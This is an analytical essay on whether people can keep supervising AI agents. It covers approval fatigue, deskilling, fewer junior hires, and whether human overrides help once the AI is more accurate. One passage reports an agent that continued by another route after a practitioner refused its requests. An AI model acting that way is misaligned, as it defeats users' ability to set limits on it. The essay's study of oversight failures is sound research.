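Unlike the control-room operator, whose only job was to watch one plant, someone who uses an AI agent is usually trying to get her own work done at the same time. Mitchell and colleagues describe how she must approve the agent's steps, judge whether they are accurate and safe, and foresee what they might lead to. Meanwhile, the agent produces plans, reasoning, tool choices and messages to other agents faster than she can read them. She may be unable to find out even something as simple as why it chose a certain tool. After enough requests, she develops approval fatigue.

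Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention. But a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks altogether, so many users have stopped reviewing commands one by one.

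Anthropic also tested people's attention directly. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew it was a study but not what it would measure. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

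The study's findings favour a product Anthropic sells, an automatic reviewer that takes over most approvals. The testers also worked in a mock environment where they had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6 percent is very low for commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous, and real users would have to catch several times as many to stop even half of them.

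Reports of damage suggest that approval often fails outside the laboratory too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, it might show a short, routine-looking command but not the script it would run, which could contain almost anything. Some reports involved both problems.

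Developers can easily mistake repeated approval for trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that it may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent, either. One practitioner turned down several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit that the refusals were meant to set.

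People can also miss errors while they are busy with a task and confident in their work. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent, and recorded where they looked and what they clicked. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a fault that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a *silent defect*, a fault that passed the checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence of a fault. The clerk who approved the payment to the false cement supplier also faced a silent defect. Bainbridge advised that machines should fail in obvious ways. That advice applies well here, but a developer can follow it only for failures that the system or its checks can detect.

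### Remedies for tired reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should give overseers' mental limits as much weight as the agent's abilities. Their remedies draw on earlier research on automation and attention.

One remedy is to add deliberate friction to the approval process. The clerk might have to say what evidence would change her mind, or record her own verdict before she sees the agent's so that its answer doesn't influence hers. Another remedy is to ask for fewer, better-chosen approvals. The agent could pay familiar suppliers within fixed limits and present related payments together, so that the clerk can concentrate on a new bank account or an unusually large sum. A third is to plant known errors in the agent's work. Yin and colleagues would use these errors as a basis for paying reviewers, but Mitchell and her co-authors would use them to find out when a reviewer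 needs a break, a different task or more training.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends rotation, enforced breaks and shifts. It says employers should drop targets that reward fast approval, and reviewers should not benefit when a payment goes through. The paper acknowledges that measuring a reviewer's attention is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge her performance. Users may also dislike tools that force them to think. The paper doesn't test these remedies, and the evidence from elsewhere is mixed so far.

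*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested one way of asking people for approval less often. 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action. Another wrote rules in advance for which kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, the agent could take freely, had to ask about, or could never take. For a third group, an AI model reviewed each action.

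The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but participants who used them blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those asked to approve each action. This was mostly because they had put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then said yes when the agent asked. Participants had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. When Yan counted the time spent writing the rules, they didn't reliably save time either.

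Paying people to think for themselves has worked better. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that incentives for independent judgement improved the joint performance of people and AI, but also increased mental load and reduced the number of tasks participants completed. A firm that bought an agent to process more invoices would lose some of the extra output if it used such incentives.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections, the first being that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. There is some evidence that people do adapt, though. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that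 new users of Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual. They seem to be moving from being in the loop to being on the loop. It is harder to know whether they interrupt at the right moments, because nobody counts the faults they miss.

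Mitchell and colleagues doubt that better explanations and displays will solve the problem, because a tired reviewer won't read an explanation closely, and a fluent explanation may increase her trust when it shouldn't. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) supports them with three user studies of people checking an agent's work. With the standard display, a long list of steps and summaries, participants missed small errors with large consequences. A new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

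Others object that better training will eventually make AI trustworthy enough to work without oversight. One reply is that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training systems on tired people's approvals may make matters worse. If developers did come close, reviewers would have to watch for even rarer errors.

### When people do catch failures

Vigilance sometimes works. In July 2026, a human reviewer stopped a harmful change during an incident in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute.

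Judging by the published figures, Yan's participants who had to approve each action blocked about 60 percent of the overreach, slightly more than the AI reviewer. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands. The gap has several possible causes, because the two experiments differ in their tasks, their participants and what counted as a failure. But vigilance research would predict a gap in this direction. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's simulated day were bad, and participants had practised on examples beforehand, whereas Anthropic's testers met a single bad command in a long run of ordinary ones.

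People also seem to pay more attention to some decisions than to others. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans for a whole task, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Many who reject a plan probably just want something different, so the rejection rate is a poor measure of how well they spot danger. The difference does show that the same people who approve commands without much attention will stop and think about a plan.

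A firm can therefore prolong useful supervision by keeping sessions short, planting errors and asking about decisions that people care about. It has to keep doing this for as long as the system runs, because people tend to become less attentive again with each week of good results.

The alternative is to let a machine do the watching and call a person when it finds something, as Bainbridge suggested. Anthropic's automatic reviewer works roughly this way. In the company's experiment, it blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, however long the session had lasted. It hands approvals back to the user after blocking three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. Bainbridge's worry about who notices when the alarm fails still applies. The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic reviewer let through. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends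 that users review the agent's actions themselves.

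## Do supervisors lose the skills they need?

Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally depends on users knowing enough to judge them. A night's sleep can restore a clerk's concentration, but not a forgotten skill such as tracing a doubtful payment.

*Deskilling* is the loss of a person's ability at a task because a machine now does it. A profession can also run short of a skill even if none of its members lose it, because newcomers who train with AI may never acquire it and employers may stop hiring the juniors who would have become expert supervisors.

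### How quickly practised skill fades

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how 19 doctors at four Polish centres performed without such a tool once they had become used to it. The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. The centres introduced the tool at the end of 2021 and switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before its introduction with examinations done without AI in the three months after.

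Before the tool was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

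Because this was an observational study, something other than AI may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. With the tool switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than before it was introduced, though that difference could be due to chance. If the difference was real, either the tool made doctors look less carefully even while it was helping them, or something else had changed.

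Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues think such experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much that quickly, and they use this argument to rule out other trends over time. They suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. That would be more like a lapse of attention than forgetting, and might be easier to reverse.

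Later research is more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before using AI and 27.2 percent afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors did better with AI, and afterwards their detection was not significantly different from where it started. But AI had not improved the experienced doctors' detection, so they may never have come to rely on it.

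The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a three-year, single-centre study by Okumura and colleagues that also found no decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, though the research team included developers of the AI system. The medical evidence makes deskilling a real possibility, but the drop found in Poland is a weak basis for predicting it everywhere.

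Airline pilots have supervised automation for much longer. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still read the instruments and control the plane by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flying, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at those tasks.

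The study was small and had no record of how well the same pilots flew before they used automation. If its pattern holds elsewhere, it is a problem for supervision, which is mostly mental work. After several years, the building firm's clerk might still remember how to enter a payment but forget what makes one suspicious.

### Learning with an AI that supplies the answers

Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who use AI agents while learning a task may never develop the basic skills that experts need. Researchers can test this more directly than skill fading, because they can randomly assign learners to work with or without AI and then test everyone without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) brings together many of these experiments.

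In one experiment, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had professional software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with access to AI scored 17 percent lower on a later quiz and didn't finish significantly faster. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, so an average engineer from the group without AI would outscore roughly three quarters of the group with it. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

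Whether people lose skills seems to depend a great deal on how the AI helps them. Bastani and colleagues studied about a thousand high-school students practising mathematics. Compared with students who had no AI, those given an ordinary GPT-4 tutor scored 48 percent higher in practice but 17 percent lower on later exams. Students given a version that offered hints instead of solutions scored 127 percent higher in practice, with no detectable loss on exams. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the benefit went to participants who asked it to explain things, but they chose to use it that way, so they may have been keener learners to begin with.

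Supervisors also need to know the specific work they are responsible for. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who programmed with ChatGPT and 26 who programmed without AI. Just after the session, 48 percent of the ChatGPT group could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85 percent of the group without AI. Two days later, 41 percent of the ChatGPT group could not recall any line, compared with 4 percent of the other group. Someone who remembers nothing of a program will find it hard to notice when an agent has changed it for the worse, though recalling a line isn't the same as understanding the program.

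Fan cautions that none of this shows how AI affects skills across a population. The experiments are small and cover particular settings, while the huge datasets on everyday AI use don't record whether users learned anything.

### Fewer beginners

Many of today's expert reviewers learned by doing routine work that AI now does. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that juniors have been making up a smaller share of the company's technical hires. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) gives the study's figures, in which juniors fell from 27 percent of technical hires in early 2025 to 9 percent in 2026, and from 21 percent to 14 percent of technical staff.

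Anthropic tripled in size in a year, so it probably still employs more junior technical staff than it used to. But for each of them it now has about six who are more senior, up from about four. AI may not be the only reason, since a famous company can choose from many experienced applicants. Still, about a third of its machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers said in April that they were hiring less because of AI. Jack Clark, one of its founders, explained in an interview that "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. People usually acquire that intuition in junior jobs. In its study, Anthropic lists several measures to protect its staff but acknowledges that "none directly address the slowdown in junior hires".

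One company's hiring is weak evidence about the wider economy, where the picture is less clear. SignalFire (2025), an investment firm, found that large technology companies were hiring less than half as many new graduates as in 2019, and it blamed tighter budgets as well as AI. By its figures, around two thirds of the fall had happened by 2023, when AI could do much less of a junior employee's work. TechInformed reports that an Anthropic labour-market study found a 14 percent drop in young people's hiring into jobs exposed to AI, but that the result was barely statistically significant.

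Enrolment in American computer and information science programmes also fell this autumn, by 12.4 percent at four-year colleges, 12.3 percent at two-year colleges and 10.4 percent among graduate students, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026).

AI is only one possible reason for the graduate decline. Spitalniak (2026), in *Colleges report declines in international enrollment amid federal restrictions*, reports that nearly six in ten colleges lost foreign graduate students. *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (The EDU Ledger, 2026) also cites limits on federal loans for graduate study. The decline extends beyond computing. Quinn (2026), in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*, reports that new full-time enrolment in science,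 engineering and health graduate programmes had already fallen about 10 percent the year before.

These explanations fit the undergraduate figures less well. Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6 percent, so something specific to computing seems to be deterring students, plausibly the worry that AI will take computing jobs. Health programmes at four-year colleges grew by 6.2 percent, which suggests that any shortage of future supervisors will vary by field.

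A shortage would also take years to appear, because today's experts will keep working. A firm that trains a junior pays for her mistakes and may lose her to a competitor once she is good, so every firm in an industry could need experienced reviewers in 2040 and still prefer that another firm train them.

### When people can supervise at a higher level

People have often given up a skill without losing control of the work. Early programmers wrote in assembly language, which spells out the individual steps a processor takes. Programmers now write more readable code, which a program called a compiler translates into those steps. Most couldn't check the compiler's output, and they don't need to. They decide what a program should do and test whether it does it. Perhaps the clerk can likewise forget how to trace a payment and concentrate on what the firm's payment policy should be.

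Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers some evidence for this view. It analyses about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent. Users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34 percent of the time by a strict measure, compared with 29 percent for people in other jobs. Knowing the subject mattered more than knowing how to code. Across all sessions, users rated as novices at the task succeeded 15 percent of the time, while those rated intermediate or better succeeded about twice as often. An accountant who has never written a program may therefore be able to direct an agent to write one, if she knows exactly which rules the accounts must satisfy.

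However, an AI model judged these successes from transcripts, partly by whether tests passed, so some may contain undetected defects. The accountant also learned those rules by doing accounts, which agents now do too. Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025, and some worried about losing deeper technical competence or becoming less able to supervise.

Programmers could safely stop reading assembly code because compilers are dependable and their failures are usually obvious. A compiler follows rules that people wrote, and when it goes wrong, the program often crashes or won't run at all. Some faults are silent, but millions of people use the same compilers, so someone usually notices them and reports them to the few specialists who can still read the output.

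Colonoscopy is different because if the doctor and the AI both miss an adenoma, the examination looks just like one in a healthy patient. The mistake may come to light only years later as a cancer, so a doctor who has lost the skill gets no warning that she needs it. The clerk who pays a false cement supplier also gets no warning until the real one complains, though the delay is shorter.

People can stop maintaining a skill when the AI system rarely fails at the task or when an easy test reveals its failures, and more tasks will meet that standard as AI improves. For other tasks, someone still has to be able to judge the work itself.

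### Keeping skills in practice

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that professionals who work with AI need regular practice without it, much as pilots have to fly without autopilot. It recommends that institutions require this practice, so that it doesn't depend on individuals' good intentions.

The building firm might be able to afford that. If it pays its reviewer $50,000 a year and she spends half a day each week tracing payments by hand, the practice costs about $5,000 a year, minus the value of the work she gets done. In medicine, some of the burden would fall on patients. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 31.9 percent of patients before they had AI and 39.5 percent with it. For every hundred patients they examined on AI-free training days, they might miss about eight whose polyps the AI would have helped them find.

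Such days might not work, either. After the Polish doctors got the AI tool, they still performed nearly half of their colonoscopies without it. If their detection rate was lower because they had lost skill, that much practice didn't prevent the loss. If it was lower because they were concentrating poorly, more practice may be the wrong remedy.

Simulators let people practise rare failures often, without endangering anyone. Casner's results suggest that pilots should spend more of this time navigating and diagnosing faults than handling the controls. AI can also coach people. In a randomised trial by Kumar and colleagues with 968 participants, some practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them, which improved their performance by about one standard deviation on most measures. Such coaching could replace some of what juniors used to learn on the job, but employers would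 have to pay for practice that produces nothing they can sell.

Certification could show whether efforts to maintain supervisors' skills are working, provided that candidates take the test without AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people systematically did better on logic puzzles while using AI than they later did alone. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website and linked them to entrants in supervised contests that ban AI. The results suggest that the contests' qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to support their practice and screen out those who use it as a substitute for practice.

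A contest problem has a clear right answer, though, and a good programmer may still be a poor judge of an agent's work. An exam for supervisors would also have to include agents' output with hidden faults, and supervisors would have to retake it as their skills faded and the agents changed. A hospital that suspends doctors who fail needs others to replace them. If it has trained no juniors, it must use the AI without a qualified supervisor or stop using it.

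## Does a supervisor still help when the system is better at the task?

A hospital takes a risk if it uses AI without a qualified supervisor, but a supervisor who can correct the system's mistakes can also overrule it when it is right. Whether she helps on balance depends on how often she does each and how often the system is wrong.

### The arithmetic of overriding

Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *g* the share of its errors that the supervisor catches and repairs, and *f* the share of its correct answers that she wrongly changes. Out of all the answers, she repairs (1 − *a*)*g* and spoils *af*. Supervision therefore raises accuracy only if

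(1 − *a*) × *g* > *a* × *f*,

which means that *a* has to be lower than *g* / (*g* + *f*).

Suppose she repairs half of the errors and spoils 2 percent of the correct answers. The break-even accuracy is 0.5 / 0.52, or about 96.2 percent. For every 1,000 answers, her effect is:

| System's accuracy | Errors she repairs | Correct answers she spoils | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
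| 90% | 50 | 18 | +32 |
| 96.2% | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| 99% | 5 | 20 | −15 |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 20 | −19.5 |

The supervisor raises accuracy by 3.2 percentage points when the system is right 90 percent of the time, and lowers it by about 1.5 points when the system is right 99 percent of the time. Her skill is the same in every row, but the better system makes fewer errors for her to fix and gives more correct answers that she might wrongly change.

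This count treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they often aren't. When the system is 99 percent accurate, the supervisor spoils about four answers for each one she repairs, so supervision again does more good than harm if an uncaught error is more than about four times as harmful as a wrong override. At 99.9 percent, the error has to be about 40 times as harmful.

Supervision could easily still help in the building firm. If the clerk wrongly holds up a good payment, she phones the supplier and the money arrives a day late, whereas the firm loses the whole sum if she misses a forged account number. But a doctor who replaces a correct diagnosis with a wrong one may leave the patient as badly off as if the AI had made the mistake. Supervision is safer when the supervisor can pause a decision and ask about it than when she can only replace it with her own.

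The numbers *g* and *f* also change as the capability gap widens. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists ways human partners can make a system's results worse, such as rejecting correct recommendations because they don't understand them. A supervisor who understands less of the system's work will probably catch fewer errors and may also spoil more correct answers. If *g* fell to 0.2 and *f* rose to 0.05, the break-even accuracy would drop to 80 percent, while the system's accuracy rose further above it.

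A supervisor who knew exactly how reliable she and the system were would overrule it only when she was more likely to be right, so she would never lower its expected accuracy. The harm comes from supervisors misjudging when they are more likely to be right than the system.

### Human and computer teams in chess

Chess players have the longest experience of working with machines that outplay them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Kasparov then promoted "advanced chess", in which each player consults a program but chooses the moves. The player therefore has the same power to override the program as the supervisor in the arithmetic.

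For some years, teams of a human and a chess program, known as centaurs, played better than programs alone. In 2005 the German correspondence player Arno Nickel, with the help of chess software, won two games and drew a third against Hydra, then the most powerful chess machine. In face-to-face games Nickel was a strong amateur, far below the level of a world champion.

The advantage of pairing a person with a chess program lasted about a decade, according to the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen. His *When Humans Add Negative Value* (2025) also describes a 2005 contest in which ZackS, a team with no strong human player, defeated a team that combined a grandmaster, another highly rated player and a chess program. Nielsen writes that ZackS always played the computer's recommended move, while Kasparov credited the two amateurs' skill at coaching several computers. Nielsen's account implies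 that the grandmaster was already making his program worse, whereas on Kasparov's account people could still help, though no longer through mastery of chess.

People stayed useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about each move. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, which introduces a 2018 collection of such games, describes opening research as a collaboration between person and engine, although engines had been too strong for the best human players since about 2005. Nielsen says the best approach now is to let the program play alone. He gives ratings of about 3,550 for the best programs and about 2,850 for top players. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 700 points lower should score fewer than two points in 100 games, but the comparison is rough because ratings for people and programs come from different pools of opponents.

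The essayist Gwern generalised from chess to predict that no useful "centaur", a person and a machine working together, would last more than ten years. In the discussion of *Gwern about centaurs* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that chess, unlike most human work, has a limited set of moves and hides nothing from either player. Gwern replied that enthusiasts for centaurs had been happy to generalise from chess while the centaurs were winning. That is a fair criticism of the enthusiasts, but it doesn't answer the objection. A chess player knows nothing about the position that the engine doesn't, and the engine is built to win, which is also the player's goal. Chess is therefore good evidence about supervisors who can contribute only their judgement, but much weaker evidence about those who have information the system lacks.

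### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people, AI and the two together performed. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two partners by 0.23. The second result depended on which partner was better at the task. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better.

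One group of researchers got both results with the same experimental design and the same pool of participants. Their AI was 73 percent accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people alone scored 55 percent and people with the AI scored 69 percent, four points below the AI alone. On the birds, people alone scored 81 percent and people with the AI scored 90 percent. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That would explain why supervisors help least where the AI outperforms them, but the pooled data can't test this hypothesis.

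There are reasons for some caution about the average loss. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect. Choosing the better partner after seeing the scores also makes the loss look slightly larger than it is, because luck affects which partner scores higher.

The newest figures are similar, however. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Across 420 papers, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 standard deviations, or by 0.20 with outliers removed. So the loss also appears with generative AI, though its size is uncertain. Because peer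 review takes time, many of these experiments probably tested models that companies have since replaced with better ones.

### Doctors with the last word

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2024 trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex written cases. Those who could use the AI model GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, while those without it had a median of 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The physicians using GPT-4 may have scored lower than it did alone because they prompted it badly or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

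A better procedure can close most of that gap. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians and a customised GPT-4 assess each case separately. The AI then wrote a comparison of the two assessments, listing agreements and disagreements and criticising each. Clinicians scored 75 percent with conventional resources, 82 percent when the AI gave a second opinion and 85 percent when it went first. The AI alone averaged 87 percent, a lead small enough to be due to chance. The doctors did much better with the AI's help, but the scores provide no evidence that their involvement improved on the AI alone.

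The AI may even have lost some of its independence. When it saw the clinician's three initial diagnoses before making its own list, the list included all three in 48 percent of sampled cases, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, also found that doctors influenced the AI, for better and for worse. A supervisor can therefore lower a system's accuracy just by telling it what she thinks, even if she never overrides it.

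*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides data for trying the override arithmetic on real doctors. In the study, 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, saw an AI's answer with its sources, and could then change their own. The published counts imply that the AI was right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent. The doctors' final answers were right in 31 of the 92 decisions where the AI was wrong, so *g* was 34 percent, and wrong in 67 of the 644 where it was right, so *f* was 10 percent. That puts the break-even accuracy at about 76 percent, well below the AI's actual accuracy.

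The doctors' final accuracy was 82.6 percent, 11.8 points higher than when they worked alone and 4.9 points lower than the AI's. In 61 of the 67 harmful decisions, the doctor started with a wrong answer and did not adopt the AI's correct one.

Doctors also sometimes gave up correct answers to defer to the AI. When the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where the AI's sources did not seem to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one source did. The share of errors a supervisor catches therefore depends partly on how convincing the errors look, and a more capable system could produce more convincing ones.

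The questions came from public collections that may have been in the AI's training data, so its 87.5 percent accuracy could overstate how well it would do with new patients. If its accuracy in a clinic were below 76 percent, and the doctors' habits stayed the same, letting them make the final decision would help. The AI also ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model well behind today's best.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with a stronger model, GPT-5.4. In it, 101 American physicians wrote care plans for difficult cases that general doctors had referred to specialists. Access to the model improved the plans, but the assisted doctors still scored below leading models working alone. They averaged only 1.8 rounds of messages with the AI and left out many of its good suggestions. If they had added every recommendation it gave them to their own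 plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the AI's.

That last result is the most encouraging for human involvement, because it means the doctors knew things the AI had missed. It also favours a different way of combining them, in which the doctor only adds to the AI's advice. More than 80 percent of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in AI systems' advice were omissions, such as failing to order a needed test, and a doctor can repair an omission by adding what is missing. She may add something harmful, but she won't delete correct advice, which is the most common way to make a good answer worse.

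### How far the medical evidence reaches

Some physicians already argue from such results that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, a person in or on the loop is likely to make its performance worse (Emanuel, Khosla and colleagues, 2026, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, JAMA). They expect AI to reach that level soon in five tasks, including diagnosis and managing chronic disease.

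The evidence for that is narrower than the claim. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that nearly all of it comes from written cases and simulations, and that two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. They also make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled clinical studies and reached the more cautious conclusion that doctors with AI did not always outperform AI alone, and that the evidence was preliminary.

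An AI that scores better on exams may also leave patients no healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI support improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. The trial didn't compare AI alone with doctors alone or with doctors overseeing AI, so it doesn't show that either of those arrangements would get better outcomes than AI alone.

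John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, insists in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to be in the loop. He asks whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Many patients probably wouldn't, and that is a good reason to offer them a doctor, even if the doctor made the diagnosis slightly less accurate.

### When the person has something to add

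In most of these experiments, the doctor and the AI read the same text. On a ward, the doctor may also see that a patient is out of breath after crossing the room, or know that he never takes his tablets. Information like this lets a supervisor catch more errors without spoiling more good answers. The building firm's clerk gains the same advantage if she phones a supplier about a new bank account. Suppose that by phoning she stops 90 percent of false payments and wrongly stops only one good payment in 1,000. Her break-even point rises to about 99.9 percent, although she is no better at judging invoices.

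Even in an unusual case, a supervisor can help only if they know something relevant and recognise that the AI lacks that information. In 2021, Liu and colleagues tested people working with AI on examples unlike its training data, where one might expect human common sense to help. According to *Confirmation bias*, the pairs did no better than the AI alone on any of three difficult tasks.

Doctors can have good grounds for rejecting an AI's advice. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians reviewed an AI's recommendations and could revise their own plans. The AI advised starting a thyroid hormone before a second test had confirmed the diagnosis, and one physician rejected that advice. The physicians mostly took useful suggestions and made few harmful changes, but the group was too small to show how common such good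 judgement is.

An information advantage can also be temporary. Once the doctor types in that the patient is breathless, the AI has that information too, and she has acted as an observer rather than a supervisor. Cameras, sensors and fuller records will reduce what only she can see. Finding out what the patient wants, such as whether he would accept a shorter life to avoid surgery, will still require asking him.

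People can also help because they make different mistakes from the AI. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people with AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because their errors partly cancelled out. No single person has the last word in a mixed group, so one doctor who insists on a wrong diagnosis can't decide the result.

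How much a human vote should count depends on how much more accurate the AI is. For a yes-or-no question on which everyone, including the AI, errs independently, the best rule weights each vote by the logarithm of its odds of being right. If doctors are right 70 percent of the time and the AI 90 percent, three doctors who agree should outvote it. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time, it takes six. As the AI improves, the doctors' votes always keep some value, but they change the outcome less often.

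People and AI can also divide the work. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. The comparison was exploratory, and tasks that divide neatly may differ in other ways from those that don't. The finding is still plausible, because a person who does only the parts she is better at has little chance to make the rest worse.

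### How people supervise experts they cannot match

The supervisor discussed so far can change individual answers, but much human supervision leaves individual decisions to the people being supervised. A company's directors may be unable to design its products, voters can't draft a budget, and a patient doesn't tell the surgeon where to cut. They judge results, ask for second opinions, sue for negligence, and dismiss or vote out people who fail them. This means they rarely replace a good decision with a worse one.

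This is the best counterexample to the idea that supervision must end when the supervisor falls behind. If it carries over to AI, a widening capability gap would change how people supervise but would not stop them. Its success with human experts relies on five premises:

- The expert works slowly enough for others to react before the harm is permanent.
- Independent rivals can offer a second opinion.
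- Results become visible, and a layperson can recognise them.
- The expert has ordinary human interests, such as money, reputation and staying out of prison.
- The supervisors can dismiss the expert, and the expert knows it.

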